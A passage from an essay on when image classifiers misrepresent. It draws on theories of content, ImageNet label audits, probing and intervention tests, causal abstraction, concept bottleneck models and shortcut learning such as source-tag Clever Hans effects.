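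| Unused content | A state is correct, but later layers do not use it | A unit correctly represents an udder but has a weight of zero to both scores | A probe reads the right answer from the activations, but changing the state does not change the output |

These failures can occur together. If H means roughly "plain coat", as on Neander's theory, then it was false of the patched cow by the fence and would not have activated under a floodlight. But a plain coat is also enough for the output layer to assign the label "horse", so a brown cow in full daylight would still be mislabeled. The error at dusk therefore combines a false state with a stand-in property, and better lighting would fix only the false state.

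A stand-in property can look like content that is too broad or too narrow. Content that is too broad covers every horse and some other animals, while content that is too narrow covers only some horses. "Plain coat" fits neither description, because it excludes piebald horses and includes brown cows. Experiments that separate an object from its usual texture or background test for stand-in properties, while experiments that change the object but keep the activations fixed test for content that is too broad.

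### Targets and forced errors

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, begins with error, whereas most theories of content begin with correct representation and then try to make room for error. He imagines a chess program that is considering a series of moves and needs to represent the resulting position. It builds a table of where the pieces would stand, but the table shows a different position, a stalemate, so the program rejects the moves. The table represents the stalemate correctly, and the error lies in using it to represent the position after the moves. Cummins calls that position the target, calls what the table actually represents its content, and defines error as a mismatch between the two.

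A representation's target depends on the function of the mechanism that produces it and on the state of the world. A simple visual system might have the function of representing the layout of nearby objects, so its target would be whatever layout is there. The layers that produce H might have the function of representing the species of the animal in the photograph. That animal was a cow, so the target would be the species cow.

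Cummins says that the use of a representation "intends" its target. Millikan (2021), in a review of the book, points out that this is a metaphor, which Cummins explains by what selection shaped the mechanism to do. So we again have to choose between labels, loss, designer and user, this time to determine a model's targets. If the contractor's labels define the task, the target for a cow at dusk might be the label the contractor would have given it rather than its species.

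Once targets and contents are separate, a representation can be true and still be an error. Cummins describes a student who has learned that people recognise letters more easily in words than alone. People also recognise letters more easily in pronounceable nonwords. When an exam asks for the best description of the effect, the student gives the answer about words only and gets it wrong. The student's representation is true but too narrow for its target. Similarly, a unit that means "plain coat" could be true of a brown cow and still be the wrong one to use for identifying its species.

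The book's next chapter, *More about Error*, defines forced errors. A system makes one when it uses a scheme of representation for some domain and applies an element of the scheme to a target that no element represents. For example, someone who has never heard of voles may take one for a mouse because they have no better option. A zoologist who makes the same mistake on a dark evening makes an unforced error, because the right representation was available.

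The donkey example in the table shows why forced errors require a distinction between target and content. If H came to mean whatever it was applied to, it would mean "horse or donkey" and be correct. If H's content determined its target, its firing would be about some absent horse and so would not be an error about the donkey. H can be wrong about the donkey only if its target is the donkey while its content is still "horse", which is possible even when the network has no better state for representing the donkey.

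Real classifiers make errors of roughly this kind. ImageNet, a widely used test for image classifiers, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, which include hamsters but not chinchillas. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) describes a large classifier that labelled a chinchilla "hamster". The error was forced only if the target was the animal. The photograph's official label was "syringe", so a correct answer was available if the target was any object in the picture with an ImageNet class.

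The network may also have had a state for chinchillas even though it had no label for them. Activations in an earlier layer might separate chinchillas from hamsters even if no output depends on the difference. Cummins distinguishes what a representational scheme can represent from a system's capacity to exploit it. For example, Galileo used the area of a figure to represent the distance that a moving body covers. When the acceleration was uneven, one side of the figure was curved. Its area still represented the distance, but the standard geometry of the time had no way to compare such areas.

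*Representation and unexploited content* argues that teleosemantics cannot account for content that a system cannot currently exploit. The problem is clearest for Millikan's theory, which ties content to what later layers need. If no later layer had ever used the difference between chinchillas and hamsters, the activations would carry information about chinchillas without representing them. Her theory therefore allows for unused content only where later layers ignore or outweigh a state that they use on other occasions. That may be enough to cover many errors in trained networks, where a large number of states contribute to every score.

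### Can a network be wrong in the same way every time?

A frozen network repeats its mistakes, but H is still right about most horses. Reliable misrepresentation is more extreme. Mendelovici (2016) defines it in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*: a representation of a property reliably misrepresents if every use of it to ascribe that property to something is false, and these uses reliably occur in the same type of circumstances.

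Colour might be an example. If nothing in the world is really coloured, every experience of something as red is false, even though ripe tomatoes reliably cause such experiences. Another of Mendelovici's examples is heaviness. People may represent it as a property an object has in itself, although what they detect depends on Earth's gravity. This would explain both why they are good at telling heavy objects from light ones and why they might wrongly infer that an object that is hard to lift on Earth would also be hard to lift on the Moon.

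Mendelovici argues that theories which base content on causes or selection cannot allow for such cases, at least when the state is useful and stable. On these theories, a state is accurate in the conditions that made it useful, so misrepresentation always requires something else to have gone wrong. Artiga, in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, replies that teleosemantics allows for most such cases. A toad that grows up in a laboratory and sees only moving food pellets will misrepresent them as flies all its life, because evolution has had no time to change what its states represent. Teleosemantics excludes only cases in which a property explains why selection favoured a state but the state represents something else. Artiga sees this exclusion as a restatement of the theory, not an objection to it. Mendelovici answers that a consequence can be unacceptable however directly it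 follows, and that philosophers shouldn't be able to prove that colours exist just by noticing that experiences of colour are useful.

A case like the toad's could arise on the farm. Suppose that the farmer sells the horses but keeps the cows and the network. H now fires only on cows, mostly at dusk. If its content comes from training, it still means "horse", so every firing misrepresents a cow as a horse. Mendelovici thinks that an evolved state like this would soon come to represent whatever now made it useful. A network with frozen weights undergoes no further selection, so its reliable misrepresentation could last as long as the network does. But H would no longer help to sort animals correctly, so this isn't the kind of case that Mendelovici thinks refutes teleosemantics.

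One possible kind of representational failure is a consistent error of measurement. Rubner (2023), in *Theories of perceptual content and cases of reliable spatial misperception*, argues that human vision makes such errors. In one experiment, people rotated a line until it seemed to continue one arm of an angle, and their settings implied that they saw angles of 30° as about 33°. In another, they judged ellipses with an aspect ratio of 0.87 to be circles. The state that represents a circle would then normally occur when there is no circle. Rubner proposes amending theories of content so that a state need only correlate with something close to what it represents, within a margin of error, provided that something explains why the correlation is only approximate.

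A network could easily acquire an error of this sort. Suppose it learns to estimate horses' heights from photographs, but a faulty measuring pole made every height in the training data 10% too large. The network then estimates 1.65 metres for a horse that is 1.50 metres tall. Its estimates are always right by the standard of its training labels, even though they never give the true heights the designer wanted.

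If another part of the system compares the network's estimate, "1.65", with the true height of a stable door, 1.60 metres, it will wrongly classify the horse as too tall to fit through. This is evidence that "1.65" means 1.65 metres in this network rather than 1.50, the horse's actual height, much as the mistake about the Moon is evidence about heaviness. Rubner's amendment would apply here because 1.50 is close to 1.65. It is harder to see how it would apply to H, since there is no obvious scale on which a cow is approximately a horse.

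### Scores that one photograph cannot refute

Researchers normally count an error whenever the class with the highest probability differs from the official label. If a network gives "horse" a probability of 0.6 for a photograph of a cow, the label "horse" is false, but the probability isn't necessarily wrong.

A network is calibrated if its scores match frequencies. For example, 60% of the photographs that it scores 0.6 for "horse" contain a horse. If a calibrated classifier with two classes gives this score to 1,000 photographs, it will label them all "horse" and, as expected, about 400 of the labels will be wrong. If the state behind the score has the content "the chance of a horse is 0.6", its correctness condition concerns a group of photographs, so a single photograph of a cow can't show that it is false. In that case, the network misrepresents the cow only when its last step replaces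 the score with the label "horse".

Calibration is a weak defence, though. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 photographs show animals at dusk, and 20 of those contain horses, as do 580 of the other 900. The total is still 600, so the network is calibrated at this score, but 0.6 is three times the proportion of horses in the dusk photographs. Whether 0.6 was right for a particular cow at dusk depends on whether we group it with all the photographs that got that score or only those from dusk, and the definition of calibration does not specify which. A network can even be calibrated without representing anything about individual photographs. If half of the animals are horses, a network that always gives 0.5 is perfectly calibrated.

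*More about Error* treats accuracy, unlike truth, as a matter of degree, and it may help to do the same here. A score of 0.6 for "horse" represents a cow less accurately than a score of 0.2 would, even if neither is false. But to call the score a misrepresentation in the full sense, a researcher would need to show that it is wrong for a whole group of similar photographs, as it is for those taken at dusk.

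### Errors in the labels

Some errors that researchers count against a model are mistakes by the people who labelled the photographs. ImageNet, the best-studied case, has a validation set of 50,000 photographs, each with one official label.

In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed the apparent mistakes of a classifier with three billion parameters on 20,000 photographs. Earlier researchers had already accepted more than one label for these photographs where appropriate, but the classifier still seemed to have made 676 mistakes. Five reviewers examined them, sometimes doing considerable research. The classifier had labeled one ordinary-looking yellow car "taxi", for example. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis, and found that the classifier was right.

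In total, 298 of the 676 apparent mistakes (44%) turned out to be correct or unclear, or to involve a faulty official label. The example in the paper's title is an unbaked bagel with the official label "dough", which the classifier had called a bagel. The panel judged about 40% of the 378 remaining mistakes to be major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who understands the classes. It also sorted all 378 by type:

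| Type of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar classes | 64.0% | A kuvasz labelled as another large white dog, a Great Pyrenees |
| Object outside the 1,000 classes | 14.3% | The chinchilla labelled "hamster" |
| Spurious correlation | 13.8% | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer |
| Unusual example of its class | 7.9% | A stove labelled "hamper" |

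These types describe how the output relates to the picture and the label, so they don't reveal which representational failure occurred. A network could confuse two breeds of dog because its state was false or because the state's content was too broad to separate them. The answer "desktop computer" suggests that the network responded to a stand-in property, but it might also have had a false state that meant "computer". Training data can provide some further evidence. For one mistake about a dishwasher, eight of the ten most similar training photographs showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. If those photographs were labeled "dishwasher", training rewarded the network for responding to dishes, and by that standard its state may have been accurate.

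Panels are slow, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues wrote a program to sort the errors of 962 models, described in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024). The program first removes errors that arise because two classes overlap or because an object in the picture lacks a label, such as a barn in a photograph labelled only "ox". Missing labels alone explained up to 60% of a model's apparent errors. The program then looks for the panel's four types and classes the rest as unexplained failures. More accurate models had a smaller share of unexplained failures, which suggests that their remaining mistakes were also milder.

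The program is less good at identifying causes. Of the 378 mistakes the panel reviewed, it left 62 unexplained and agreed with the panel on 73.1% of the rest, but most of this agreement involved confusions between similar classes. The panel had attributed 52 mistakes to spurious correlations, and the program put only seven of them in that category. To identify a spurious correlation, the program checks whether the wrong answer names something that often appears alongside an object in the picture, which can't establish that the object caused the wrong answer.

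More recent audits have found many more faulty labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators to relabel the whole validation set from scratch. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. The new labels are open to dispute, because the annotators were not wildlife experts and saw suggestions from models, which may have influenced them.

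Correcting labels raises some models' measured accuracy more than others'. When Kisel, Volkov and colleagues relabelled 625 classes for an earlier study, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), the measured accuracy of language models with vision rose by 6 to 10.8 percentage points, while that of EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet's original labels, hardly changed. (Part of any gain comes from more lenient scoring, since any correct label now counts.) This is probably because training on ImageNet teaches a classifier the habits of ImageNet's labellers, including their mistakes. Volkov and colleagues' full relabelling supports this explanation. EVA-02 was more accurate overall than GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, by 91.4% to 77.6%. But on the 2,763 photographs with a single correct label that differed from the original one, EVA-02 scored 35.6% and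 GPT-5.4 scored 46.1%. Like the farm network that learned from the careless contractor, EVA-02 meets the standard of its labels better than it meets the designer's aim.

Photographs that every model gets wrong are a poor place to look for misrepresentation, because many of them are mislabelled. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels on the validation set and found 1,892 photographs that all of them got wrong. Of those whose labels could be judged from the new annotations, 61% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% for the whole set (69% and 15.7% under an older relabelling). Only 11% of the judged photographs had a correct label and a single kind of labelled object, with no classifier naming anything present.

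Wrong labels can also hide real errors among the apparent successes. Guo rescored the best of 103 classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that an earlier model had misclassified under every crop the researchers tried. When Guo accepted only classes that annotators had found in the picture, 26% of the classifier's errors became successes, but 13% of its successes became errors because it had received credit for naming things that weren't there. More than one verdict in six changed, but accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. An error rate can therefore be nearly right even when many of the verdicts behind it are wrong, but a claim that a network misrepresented a particular photograph depends on the verdict for that photograph.

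## How can one test whether an internal state misrepresents?

To find out whether a state inside a network was false, a researcher needs to know what information the state carries, whether later layers use it, and whether a different state would have led to a better output. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* turns these requirements into three criteria. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

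Harding wrote the criteria for language models. In one made-up example, the model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. The same criteria work for images if a photograph replaces the sentence and an animal's species replaces the part of speech. They are relative to a task that the researcher has to specify, so they don't determine whether the labels, the loss, the designer or the user sets the standard. Once someone has chosen a standard, researchers can use the criteria to help decide which experiments to run.

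### What information does the state carry?

Harding divides a network at some layer. The upstream system turns an input *s* into a vector of activations *h*(*s*), and the downstream system turns that vector into an output. If *Z* is the property of interest, here the species, the activations carry this much information about it:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid h)$$

$H(Z)$ is the entropy of *Z*, which measures the uncertainty about the species before looking at the activations, and $H(Z\mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The symbol $H(\cdot)$ denotes entropy, not the unit H. Half of the 2,000 farm photographs show horses, so $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. Knowing whether H fires leaves 0.36 bits, and subtracting this from 1 bit gives the earlier figure of 0.64 bits.

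For a real layer with thousands of units, nobody can calculate $H(Z\mid h)$ directly. Researchers instead train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the species from the activations, and measure its loss on photographs it hasn't seen. With the usual −log *p* loss, now measured in bits, the expected loss can't be lower than $H(Z\mid h)$, because no probe can remove more uncertainty about the species than the activations do. Subtracting the loss from $H(Z)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the species.

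For example, a probe that gives "horse" a probability of 90% when H fires and 10% when it doesn't has an average loss of 0.37 bits on the farm photographs, so H must carry at least 0.63 bits. A probe that gives 99.9% and 0.1% makes the same guesses but has a loss of 0.69 bits, which shows only that H carries at least 0.31 bits. A high loss therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

Mutual information is a property of activations across many photographs. A single activation is informative only relative to some way of decoding it. Harding therefore measures the information in one activation vector by how certain a probe's prediction is, whether or not it is right. When H fires for the cow at dusk, the probe gives a 90% probability of a horse. By this measure the activation is quite informative about the species, but it is misleading because the animal is a cow.

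Even when a probe succeeds, an experimenter can mistake a response to one property for a response to another. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine an experimenter who looks for a brain response to ripeness but tests only a variety of apple that turns from green to red as it ripens. A response to redness would then carry much information about ripeness. The experimenter should use a variety that can be green when ripe, and check whether the response still differs between ripe and unripe apples of the same colour.

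Suppose that H fired on every animal with a plain coat and on no others. It would carry information about species, because more horses than cows have plain coats. But H would not vary among plain animals or among patched ones, so it would carry no information about species within either group. This check covers only the alternatives that someone thought to include.

### Do later layers use the information?

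A probe can also find information that the rest of the network ignores, as with the unused udder unit. To test whether the network uses the information, Harding proposes an *ablate* intervention, which changes *h*(*s*) so that probes for the species become less certain while probes for other properties give roughly the same predictions as before. If the output then gets worse in an expected way, the network was using the information about the species.

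The phrase "in an expected way" excludes some misleading results. After someone ablates the species in a photograph of a horse, the scores for "horse" and "cow" should move closer together. In the invented network, setting H to 0.5 makes both scores 1. If a network with more labels became confident that the photograph showed a tractor, the intervention probably damaged something else.

Harding needs the condition on other properties because the same activations can carry information about many things. A researcher who tries to erase information about whether a noun is singular might accidentally corrupt information about the sentence's grammatical structure, and then attribute the resulting errors to the loss of the information about the noun.

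It is hard to say which probes should count. The later layers never explicitly output a species, so Harding uses probes as proxies for the ways those layers might decode the activations. A proxy has to be accurate. It also has to be plausible, which might mean that it is linear and no larger than necessary. An intervention should ideally affect every such probe, because otherwise the later layers might still recover the species in a way the researcher missed. In practice, Harding suggests training several probes and treating them as a sample of the suitable ones.

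### Would correcting the state repair the output?

Two further interventions test for error. A *modify* intervention moves the probes' predictions towards some chosen answer *q*, again without much effect on other properties. If *a* is the intervention, each suitable probe *g* must satisfy

$$D_{KL}\big(q \,\|\, g(a(h(s)))\big) < D_{KL}\big(q \,\|\, g(h(s))\big)$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A *correct* intervention is a modify intervention in which *q* is the truth. On Harding's definition, *h*(*s*) misrepresents *Z* if a correct intervention improves the output in an expected way.

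| Intervention | Effect on the probes | Useful test photograph | Expected effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate | Less certain of the species | A horse with the label "horse" | The scores for "horse" and "cow" move closer together |
| Modify | Closer to a chosen species | Any horse or cow | The label moves towards the chosen species, even if that is wrong |
| Correct | Closer to the true species | A cow with the label "horse" | The label moves towards "cow" |

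For the cow at dusk, the correct distribution gives "cow" a probability of 1. The first probe gave it only 10%, a divergence of 3.3 bits. Setting H to zero raises the probe's probability for "cow" to 90% and cuts the divergence to 0.15 bits. It also lowers the horse score from 1.6 to 0, below the fixed cow score of 1, so the label changes to "cow". Given both results, H seems to have misrepresented the species.

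But setting H to zero would also move a probe for coats from "plain" to "patched". The repair doesn't show whether H was false about the species or about the coat, and strictly speaking it isn't a correct intervention, because it changes both. Harding recognises this problem with correlated properties, and suggests comparing the side effects of an intervention with those of random changes of the same size, or testing on inputs that have one property without the other, such as a brown cow in daylight. But H is a single number, and none of its values stands for a cow with a plain coat. A real layer has many more units, so it might contain separate directions for species and coat that a researcher could change one at a time.

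Harding also distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. If no probe can recover the species from a layer, that layer does not misrepresent the species, no matter how many wrong labels the network produces.

### Should misrepresentation be a criterion?

*Representation in large language models* argues that the third criterion doesn't belong on the list. Its own definition requires that a state carry information about a feature that the system can exploit, that exploiting this information enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state help cause that behaviour. The definition leaves out error because success depends on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether the representation is accurate. A person who reads a good map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways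 will do fine on the highways.

However, both examples depend on the idea that a map can be accurate or inaccurate, so they don't show that something could represent without being able to misrepresent. The paper also mentions knowledge, which represents the world but can't be false. Yet a state that counts as knowledge would presumably have been a false belief if the world had been different.

The objection is more serious when the correct intervention is used as a test. Correcting the side streets on the driver's map wouldn't improve a trip along the highways, so the test would miss those errors. Similarly, suppose H fires on a cow, but another unit detects the udder and outweighs H, so the label is right. Correcting H wouldn't change the label, but it would raise the probability of "cow", so a researcher could detect the error by measuring the loss. If a false state has no effect on a task,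 however, measuring performance on that task won't reveal the error.

The same paper objects to defining representation relative to one task. A map of Toronto helps explain trips between any two points in the city. Likewise, if a network represents horses, this should help explain how it counts or locates them as well as how it labels them. Harding's test can partly meet this objection, because a researcher can repeat it on several tasks. Agreement among the results would be better evidence than a single repaired label.

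### A network that compares two pairs

Correcting one state doesn't show how several states work together. To study how they do, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, which Harding wrote with Atticus Geiger and Thomas Icard, compares a network with a simple causal model. The causal model is a causal abstraction of the network if it correctly predicts the effects of intervening on the network's states.

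Its main example is a task from psychology. A child or animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs stand in the same relation, which they do if both pairs match or neither does. In a simple circuit that models this task, B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second does, and a final step checks whether B₁ and B₂ agree.

The paper then gives a small handmade network, simplified from one in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). It has four inputs, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and two hidden layers of four units each. In the first hidden layer, two units compare $x_1$ with $x_2$ by computing max(0, $x_1 - x_2$) and max(0, $x_2 - x_1$), and the other two compare $x_3$ with $x_4$ in the same way. Both units for a pair are zero if its inputs are equal, and otherwise one is positive. Their sum is the size of the difference, $d_1 = |x_1 - x_2|$ or $d_2 = |x_3 - x_4|$.

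The second hidden layer computes max(0, $d_1 - d_2$), max(0, $d_2 - d_1$), $d_1$ and $d_2$. The output layer gives the first two a weight of 1 and the last two a weight of −0.99, so the output is

$$y = \max\big(0,\; |d_1 - d_2| - 0.99\,(d_1 + d_2)\big)$$

An output of zero means "same relation", and anything higher means "not the same".

To test whether the first hidden layer plays the role of B₁ and B₂, a researcher can copy activations from one run into another, a method called an interchange intervention or activation patching. With the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches, so *y* is 0.01, which correctly means "not the same". If the researcher replaces the activations for the second pair with those from a run in which that pair was (0, 1), $d_2$ becomes 1 and *y* falls to zero, which means "same relation". Setting B₂ to "different" changes the circuit's output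 in the same way.

More generally, the circuit *C* abstracts the network *N* if, for every intervention *i* of the permitted kind,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(C_{\omega(i)})$$

Here ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the circuit, and τ translates the network's resulting states into the circuit's. The network passes the test if intervening on it and then translating the resulting states gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the circuit with it. The small network passes perfectly for inputs of 0 and 1.

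The circuit allows only two values for each input, but the network accepts any number. Suppose the inputs are shades of grey, and that any difference in shade means that a pair doesn't match:

| Input | $d_1$ | $d_2$ | Output *y* | Network's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Same relation | Same relation |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Same relation | Same relation |
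| (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | Not the same | Not the same |
| (1, 0, 0.500, 0.504) | 1 | 0.004 | 0.002 | Not the same | Same relation |
| (1, 1, 0.500, 0.504) | 0 | 0.004 | 0.00004 | Not the same | Not the same |

In the fourth row, neither pair matches, so the answer should be "same relation". But *y* is 0.996 − 0.99 × 1.004, or about 0.002, so the network gives the wrong answer. Did the units for the second pair misrepresent it as matching?

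If content depends on how earlier layers produce a state, the units did not misrepresent the pair. They respond to differences, and one responded to this difference with an activation of 0.004. The error came from the later layers, which discounted that response. If content depends on how later layers use a state, the units arguably did misrepresent the pair, since their activations led to the answer that would have been right for a matching pair.

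The last row makes the second reading harder to defend. The units for the second pair have exactly the same activations as in the fourth row, but here the later layers treat the small difference as a difference, and the network answers correctly. How the network uses 0.004 depends on the first pair, so that use doesn't give this state a single content.

Harding's test doesn't resolve the question either. A probe that checks whether the two units for the second pair are exactly equal already predicts "different", so there is nothing to correct. But a probe trained on inputs of 0 and 1 might treat any difference below 0.5 as a match. For that probe, changing the activation from 0.004 to 1 would be a correct intervention and would repair the answer. Whether the state was false depends on which probe is the better proxy for the later layers, and in this network neither probe fits those layers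 in both rows.

### A more exact model with no error in it

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* raises a difficulty for its own account of misrepresentation. Suppose a trained network follows the simple circuit except for one pair, which it seems to misrepresent as matching. A more complicated model with the exception built in fits the network perfectly, and under that model the network's response to the pair is normal behavior. According to the paper's theory, the network strictly implements the complicated model. Counting the response as a misrepresentation therefore requires preferring the simpler, less accurate model.

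This is much like the disjunction problem. The paper suggests two reasons for preferring the simple model anyway. First, a larger system might treat the odd answer as an error and tend to correct it. The simple model would then describe what the network is moving towards, as in Buckner's theory. Second, simple models might better predict what a network will do with new inputs.

The second reason doesn't always favour the model that contains the error. With shades of grey, the small network answers "same relation" when both pairs match, or when the smaller difference is at least 1/199 of the larger one. This rule is only slightly more complicated than the circuit, and it correctly predicts every answer, including the wrong one in the fourth row. Someone who wanted only to predict the network would choose the rule. The fourth answer is called an error because somebody wanted the network to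 compare relations, and that comes from the task, not from the network's causal structure.

Networks that learn the task from examples are harder to analyze because each variable of the circuit tends to be spread over many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) still found the circuit in trained networks by rotating the activation space to line up the relevant directions with the circuit's variables. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), vision transformers (a common type of image network) performed a version of the task with pictures. They represented the separate objects at an early stage and the relations between them at a later one, so a similar analysis seems possible for images.

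Rotation is a fairly modest translation, but if researchers may use any translation they like, causal abstraction becomes too easy to satisfy. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a network that solves a task then implements every algorithm for that task that it is large enough to hold. The translations are extremely complex, and the researchers had great difficulty finding them. Still, the result means that a successful intervention is weak evidence about content if it relied on a very flexible translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that such translations give a network's user real control over its output, but doubt that they explain much, because they may fail on inputs not used to find them.

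### Correcting the concepts in a vision model

Concept bottleneck models are a natural place to try the correct intervention because, unlike most vision networks, they have units intended to stand for particular properties. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave one layer of a network one unit for each concept on a list, and trained each unit to match its concept. The final layers choose a label using only the values of these units. One model graded arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and another sorted photographs of birds into 200 species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour.

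Koh and colleagues then replaced some of the predicted concepts with their true values. For the x-rays, graded from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird labels also became substantially more accurate, but only after several groups of concepts had been corrected. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) later reported steady improvements as true concepts replaced predicted ones.

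Supplying wrong values is also informative. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models with higher scores on a measure of concept integrity improved more when given correct values and deteriorated more when given incorrect ones. Harding's modify intervention should have this effect if the final layers depend on the concepts.

These results are evidence that the final layers use the concept units, but weaker evidence that each unit represents the concept it is named after. In one of Koh and colleagues' x-ray models, which was trained with much more weight on predicting the grade than on predicting the concepts, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error. The final layers had apparently learned to use these units for something other than the named concepts.

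Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a similar problem by training x-ray models with only one concept each. When they trained the concept unit and the final layers together, the typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. When they gave a model the concept's true value instead, the error was between 0.59 and 0.80. The unit predicted the grade better than the true value did, so it must have carried other information about the grade. They also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects a unit. The "wing pattern" unit responded to the whole bird, and the "leg color" unit didn't respond particularly to the legs, though Margeloiu and colleagues warn that saliency maps may not suit these models.

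In later experiments, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, 2024) directly altered the parts of an image that should be irrelevant to a concept. They searched for the most disruptive change, compared images in which the concept had the same true value, and masked regions that belonged to other concepts. Many models' concept predictions changed when they should not have. If a unit named "red fruit" responds to a fruit bowl instead, explaining the label by the unit's name is wrong, even when the label is correct.

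Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, traced much of the problem in the bird models to the training labels. Koh and colleagues had used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same concept labels, whether or not each feature was visible in a particular photograph. These species labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time, yet an ordinary concept bottleneck model matched the species labels 95% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from careless annotators, but a model can easily exceed 82% by recognising the species and predicting its typical concepts.

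Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each concept from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, to see which parts of a bird mattered. They checked how often the patch with the strongest response was near the right part of the body. When they trained the model with one set of labels per species, the patch was near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model predicted most concepts about bodies, wings and tails from the head, which is a good guide to the species. When they trained it on annotations of individual photographs instead, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, although the model still rarely found the tail or legs.

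They also blurred the relevant part of the bird in a concept embedding model, a popular variant that passes extra information about each concept to the final layers. The average concept score, which a user would inspect, fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. But the predicted species changed in 19% of cases, so the blurred part did matter to the output.

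Suppose one of these models gives a brown-winged bird a high score for "black wing", mostly because of its head. A birdwatcher who corrects the score may well fix the label. But Saralajew and colleagues point out that the final layers learned to use this score as evidence about the species, so they use the corrected score that way too, rather than as evidence about the wing. The researchers did not test corrections directly. If they are right, the fix shows that the score affected the label, but not that the score ever represented the wing's colour. It might have accurately represented a head typical of black-winged species.

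## Does a classifier that relies on texture or background misrepresent the object?

A shortcut is a property that a model relies on because it goes with the right label in the training data, even though it does not in general. A model takes a shortcut when it uses a bird's head to predict the colour of its wing, for example. Researchers also call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to subtle facial expressions of the people questioning him, and could not answer when he could not see their faces. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) repeats a common example for vision models, a network that learns to recognise cows from photographs of them in pastures and then fails on cows on beaches.

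Suppose that a network labels a sofa "horse" because the cover looks like a horse's coat. Either a state that meant "horse" was false, or a state correctly represented a stand-in property, the horse-like coat. To find out which reading is right, researchers can vary texture, shape and background separately:

| Photograph | A state for horses | A state for horse-like coats | A state for pastures |
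|---|---|---|---|
| A horse in a pasture, with its coat blurred | On, if the outline is clear | Off | On |
| A sofa with a horse-like cover | Off, if the outline is clear | On | Off |
| A horse on a beach | On | On | Off |
| An empty pasture | Off | Off | On |

These predictions assume that a state for horses relies on several kinds of evidence. A state that meant "horse" but relied only on texture would respond just like a state for coats, so we could not tell the two apart using any set of photographs.

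The two readings suggest different repairs. If the state represented horses and was false, the earlier layers need better evidence, for example from training photographs in which the coat doesn't indicate which animal it is. If the state represented coats and was accurate, developers can keep it and reduce its effect on the horse score, provided that another state represents horses better. Users could also leave the network unchanged and read the label "horse" as "something with a horse-like coat".

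### Source tags

Some shortcuts are not part of the scene. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that uses statistics of small image patches. Both did very well on horses. To see why, the researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from an output score and divides it among the pixels.

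For certain horse photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's score came mainly from the lower left corner, where a tag gave the picture's source, while the deep network's score came mainly from the horse and rider. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. Cutting out the tag made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident but hardly affected the deep network. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

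It would be odd to say that the part of the classifier that responded to the tag misrepresented the Ferrari as a horse, because the tag was really there. But the horse score is also a state of the classifier, and training fitted it to the label "horse", so by that standard it was false. Both readings of the error can be right, because they can apply to states at different stages. The remaining dispute is over how far back from the output we should keep assigning the content "horse".

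The deep network also used a shortcut. It recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that the software added to make photographs square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected the relevance maps by eye, and found it only after a program grouped similar maps.

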